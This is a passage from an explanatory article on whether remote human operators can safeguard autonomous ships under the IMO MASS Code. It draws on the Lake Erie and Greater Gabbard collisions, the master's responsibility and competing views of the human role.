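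Another objection is that conditions that cause the software to fail may cause the operator to fail too. If fog obscures the cameras' view, an operator ashore watching the same video can't see through it either. The best reply is that the operator can still help in cases where only the software fails. A person knows what a diver's flag means and can call another ship to agree on a manoeuvre, as the officers in Jose and colleagues' study wanted to do. An operator is therefore more likely to help with problems of interpretation and negotiation than with problems of perception, where human and software often depend on the same sensors.

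The weakest premise is that the ship will alert the operator in time. A hazard can appear too late for anyone ashore to respond, or the software may fail to detect it. Van den Broek's planned triggers, such as an alert before every harbour approach, reduce this risk because the operator is then already watching if the software misses a fishing boat. But they do little about an unlit boat on the open sea, and each added trigger takes more of the operator's time, until the operator is supervising almost continuously.

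As for authority, the Code provides for an override that is simple, independent and immediate. The Ocean Autonomy article argues that an override or a final approval button gives only the appearance of control if the operator lacks the information, understanding or opportunity to use it. The Code also calls for ample time and sufficient information, but it sets no measure for either, so a ship could formally comply and still leave its operator unable to help.

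Even if each premise usually holds, all of them hold together less often. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship calls in time in 95% of the cases that need a human, the operator chooses the right action in 95% of those, and the action works in 95% of those. The safeguard would then fail in about 14% of the cases that need a human.

A fallback state that worked in nine in ten of these cases would leave only one or two failures. However, the software can't start a fallback or call the operator in response to a hazard it hasn't detected. If all five missed calls had this cause, about six cases in 100 would still go wrong. A human on standby is therefore not a sufficient safeguard alone. Adding a fallback helps greatly when the operator is slow or mistaken, but undetected hazards require better sensors or somebody who is already looking.

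### Two collisions and a thin record

On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motor yacht on Lake Erie ran into a 15.7-foot uncrewed research craft belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The craft became entangled in one of the yacht's propeller pods, and the two were towed ashore still joined together (NOAA, 2024). One person had a minor injury.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in October 2026. Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that the craft was in a mode that returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. It could not assess or avoid traffic. A pilot ashore was monitoring the craft, but the NTSB found this monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions, which effectively left the craft without a proper lookout.

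The craft could not request help in time because it had no way to detect that it needed any. Its pilot was the only safeguard on the craft's side against a collision, but was monitoring it as if it could operate safely on its own.

More attentive monitoring might not have been enough. The craft showed only about a foot of hull above the water and could not sound a warning. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, reports that the yacht's driver never saw the craft, had folded down the radar mast and was not monitoring the VHF radio. The driver would probably not have heard a radio call from the pilot. The pilot could have tried to move the craft out of the way, but only if they had noticed the yacht early enough.

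In one of its six recommendations, the NTSB asked NOAA to match its remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location. This is more useful than a general duty to monitor, because a level of attention that is enough for a craft that avoids traffic by itself might be far too low for one that only holds its position.

The second collision happened on 19 September 2025 in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, off the east coast of England. The Iceni Legend, a 22.4-metre vessel carrying six people, hit the X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed craft that was surveying the seabed. The skies were clear and the swell was half a metre. The Iceni Legend returned to port with a damaged bow, and the X18 sank.

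The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) says investigators considered whether the vessels could see and communicate with each other. It doesn't say what anyone ashore saw or did, so until the full report appears, the collision isn't evidence for or against human intervention.

In both cases a crewed vessel ran into a small craft. Neither involved a cargo ship whose software called an operator to take control, which is the situation that matters most for supervised autonomy. A longer list of accidents would also leave out the collisions that operators prevented, because those produce no casualty reports.

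To calculate an accident rate, researchers would also need to know how many of these craft are operating and for how long, which even the authorities don't always know. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reported in July that the US Coast Guard had found several uncrewed operations in and near major West Coast port approaches that nobody had coordinated with its local port officials. The public record contains too little information to show how often a remote operator's intervention works.

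### "Always able and prepared"

Under IMO's Code, remote operators and onboard crew who manage a ship's operations should "always be able and prepared to take over" its autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No arrangement could meet this standard if it is read literally, because a takeover can carry some risk even when the operator is at the controls, as the ferry simulator showed. Under other, more realistic provisions, takeovers need only minimise risk.

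The word "always" raises the harder question of whether the operator has to supervise continuously. If "prepared" means sitting at the controls with an up-to-date picture of the traffic, the Code rules out constrained autonomy, in which the operator can do other work until the software alerts them. It would probably also rule out assigning one navigator to several ships. If "prepared" means able to respond before the software runs out of time, both are possible.

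The rest of the Code fits better with supervision that is not continuous. Under the Code, operators should have ample time "to establish situational awareness", but someone who had been watching all along would already have that awareness. The Code also has rules for centres that operate several ships, and an operator can't give every ship full attention at once.

However, autonomous ships must also comply with the international collision regulations, which require a proper lookout at all times. Swanson mentions a study in which a Coast Guard officer argued that uncrewed vessels fail to comply with the rules on keeping a watch. Software might reasonably count as a lookout while the operator does something else if it has good sensors, but it should not if it only holds a position, as the Lake Erie craft's software does.

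Some companies are already planning for supervision that isn't continuous. The Korean study of an ore carrier whose bridge is sometimes empty involves the navigation software firm Avikus. Its co-chief executive, Jaeho Kang, expects the concept to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, the shipowner will use the vessel's operational data to decide when the bridge can be empty, taking crew response times into account.

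That approach is right as long as the owner plans for the slowest response. Masters estimated that they need about three minutes on average in an emergency. If the owner allowed only that long, the bridge could be empty at times when slower officers would arrive too late.

A mandatory version of the Code could make this clear by replacing "always" with a stated response time for each mode of operation. The owner would have to show that operators can respond within that time and that the ship can stay safe for longer than that. For a ship entering port, the time might be a few seconds, which would in effect require continuous supervision.

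### The master's responsibility and the capability gap

The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times and in every mode, whether on board or ashore. Under IMO's Code, the master should therefore receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times, and should have the means to intervene. The company's safety management system should also preserve the master's overriding authority.

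These powers may not be enough. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention the job requires. The article also separates operational responsibility from legal liability and from the accountability of the companies that design, deploy or operate the software. The Code assigns operational responsibility to the master, calls for software that auditors can trace to the companies behind it, and leaves liability to other law.

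Suppose a master ashore is in charge of an uncrewed cargo ship travelling at 12 knots. The ship first detects a small boat 200 metres ahead, finds no safe manoeuvre and alerts the master at once. The ship will reach the boat in about 32 seconds. If the master needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and choose an action, about 12 seconds remain, which is too little time for a loaded ship to turn or slow down much. The table applies the four dimensions of control that Neves da Luz identifies.

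| Dimension | What the master needs | What happens in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Accurate and understandable information | The display shows open water until the alert |
| Temporal | A real opportunity to intervene | 12 seconds remain after the master has decided |
| Organisational | Clear lines of authority | Clear if the master is at the controls, less so if another operator has the watch |
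| Evidentiary | Records that show what happened | The logs should show when the ship detected the boat, when it sent the alert and what the master ordered |

The master has the authority to act and a working override, but no useful opportunity to intervene. Blaming the master for failing to steer clear would be unfair and would not help prevent another collision.

The master may still have made a mistake earlier. The Code requires the master to approve the voyage plan. If the master approved a full-speed route through a fishing ground on a day when waves were expected to clutter the radar, they had hours to make that decision. Investigators should look at such decisions, and at who chose the sensors and set the alert thresholds, before examining the last 32 seconds.

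The master of a conventional ship also answers for collisions that happen while the master is asleep, but that master leaves the bridge to an officer who can act in the last few seconds and can be told to call early. A master ashore may have to accept alert thresholds that a software designer chose. The responsibility would be more meaningful if the master ashore could order earlier alerts, a lower speed or continuous supervision for a difficult stretch.

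A human on standby may have plenty of time to respond but lack the means. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to require the masters of their ships to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore might hear a distress call an hour before the ship reaches a sinking yacht, but the ship may have no way to lift anyone out of the water. The Code therefore provides for rescue equipment that people can use safely without a crew on board, and for a safe place for survivors. Without these, the master can't fully carry out the duty, however good the screens and the communications link are.

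Neves da Luz wants the experience-building phase to test whether masters can exercise control in practice, as well as count voyages without casualties. The proposed scenarios include transfers of command between centres, poor links, simultaneous alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the software under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than routine voyages. Collecting them would also start to fill the gap in the public record, especially if companies had to report successful interventions too.

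### Five views of the human's role

People disagree about what the human should do, partly because they have different vessels in mind. A research craft that can't avoid traffic needs a different kind of supervision from an ore carrier in mid-ocean.

Software can't alert an operator to a hazard it hasn't detected, so somebody should always be watching. The Code comes close to requiring this if its demand for operators who are "always" prepared is read strictly. Continuous attention is clearly right for craft like the one on Lake Erie, and the NTSB's findings support it. But people are poor at watching reliable machines, as Chan's compass experiments suggest, so an owner who pays for a continuous watch may get much less attention than expected.

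Under the constrained autonomy that Rødseth and colleagues developed at SINTEF, the automation keeps the ship safe until the operator is ready. Of the five approaches, only this one deals directly with the time an absent operator needs to respond. It also gives people a more manageable task, since responding to an alert within two minutes is easier than staying alert for four hours. But it depends on the software detecting when it is reaching its limits, and it is least reliable when the software is wrong but reports high confidence.

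Veitch and Alsos concluded in *A systematic review of human-AI interaction in autonomous ship systems* that operators do more for safety than serve as a backup. Much of an operator's most useful work can happen before any alarm, such as slowing one ship so that two don't reach port together, or labeling a radar echo as a rain shower in the software. This work also keeps operators familiar with the ship, which should help them take over faster.

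The evidence for this view is mostly indirect. The most common risk-assessment tools in the studies Veitch and Alsos reviewed were System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find ways that control of a system can fail, and Bayesian networks, which combine the probabilities of linked events. Both can help identify where an operator should matter, but neither measures how many accidents operators have prevented. More active operators would also have less time for other ships, so owners would save less than expected.

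One position is that crew should stay on board, because they can repair a pump, fight a fire, help someone out of the water and take control when the communications link is down. MARIN took a version of this position for inland vessels without a reliable fallback. The seafarers' organisations have been more moderate than one might expect. The International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the transport workers' federation ITF and the Nautical Institute are among the co-sponsors of Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission to IMO that doesn't demand that crews always stay on board.

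The draft proposed that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, and that remote operators should not be given any task they can't carry out safely and effectively from shore. The adopted Code includes both provisions. The draft also proposed waiting until the experience-building phase to decide whether one master can be responsible for several ships, although an IMO working group had already supported allowing it in principle. Under the rule on remote operators' tasks, the case for keeping a crew depends on the task. On an electric ferry that crosses a fjord in 20 minutes, every repair may be able to wait until it docks, but a ship two weeks from port probably has many that can't.

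One option is to rely less on humans as automation improves. Avikus and its partners are moving this way with the empty bridge, which The Maritime Executive describes as an early test of whether the technology can improve safety and reduce labour hours. People cause accidents as well as prevent them. The Manawanui's crew did not notice that the ship was on autopilot, and the person driving the yacht on Lake Erie never saw the research craft. Software doesn't get bored, and as it learns to handle more situations, there are fewer human takeovers that can go wrong.

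Ocean Autonomy's article argues that greater autonomy makes humans more important, because it concentrates their responsibility in fewer and more demanding situations. This is true of each intervention, but the ship can still become safer overall if dangerous situations decline enough to outweigh the operator's loss of practice. The owner would need evidence of both, and the operator's performance is harder to measure when real interventions are rare. With one intervention a year, it would take decades to collect enough data, so the evidence about operators would have to come from simulators and unannounced drills.
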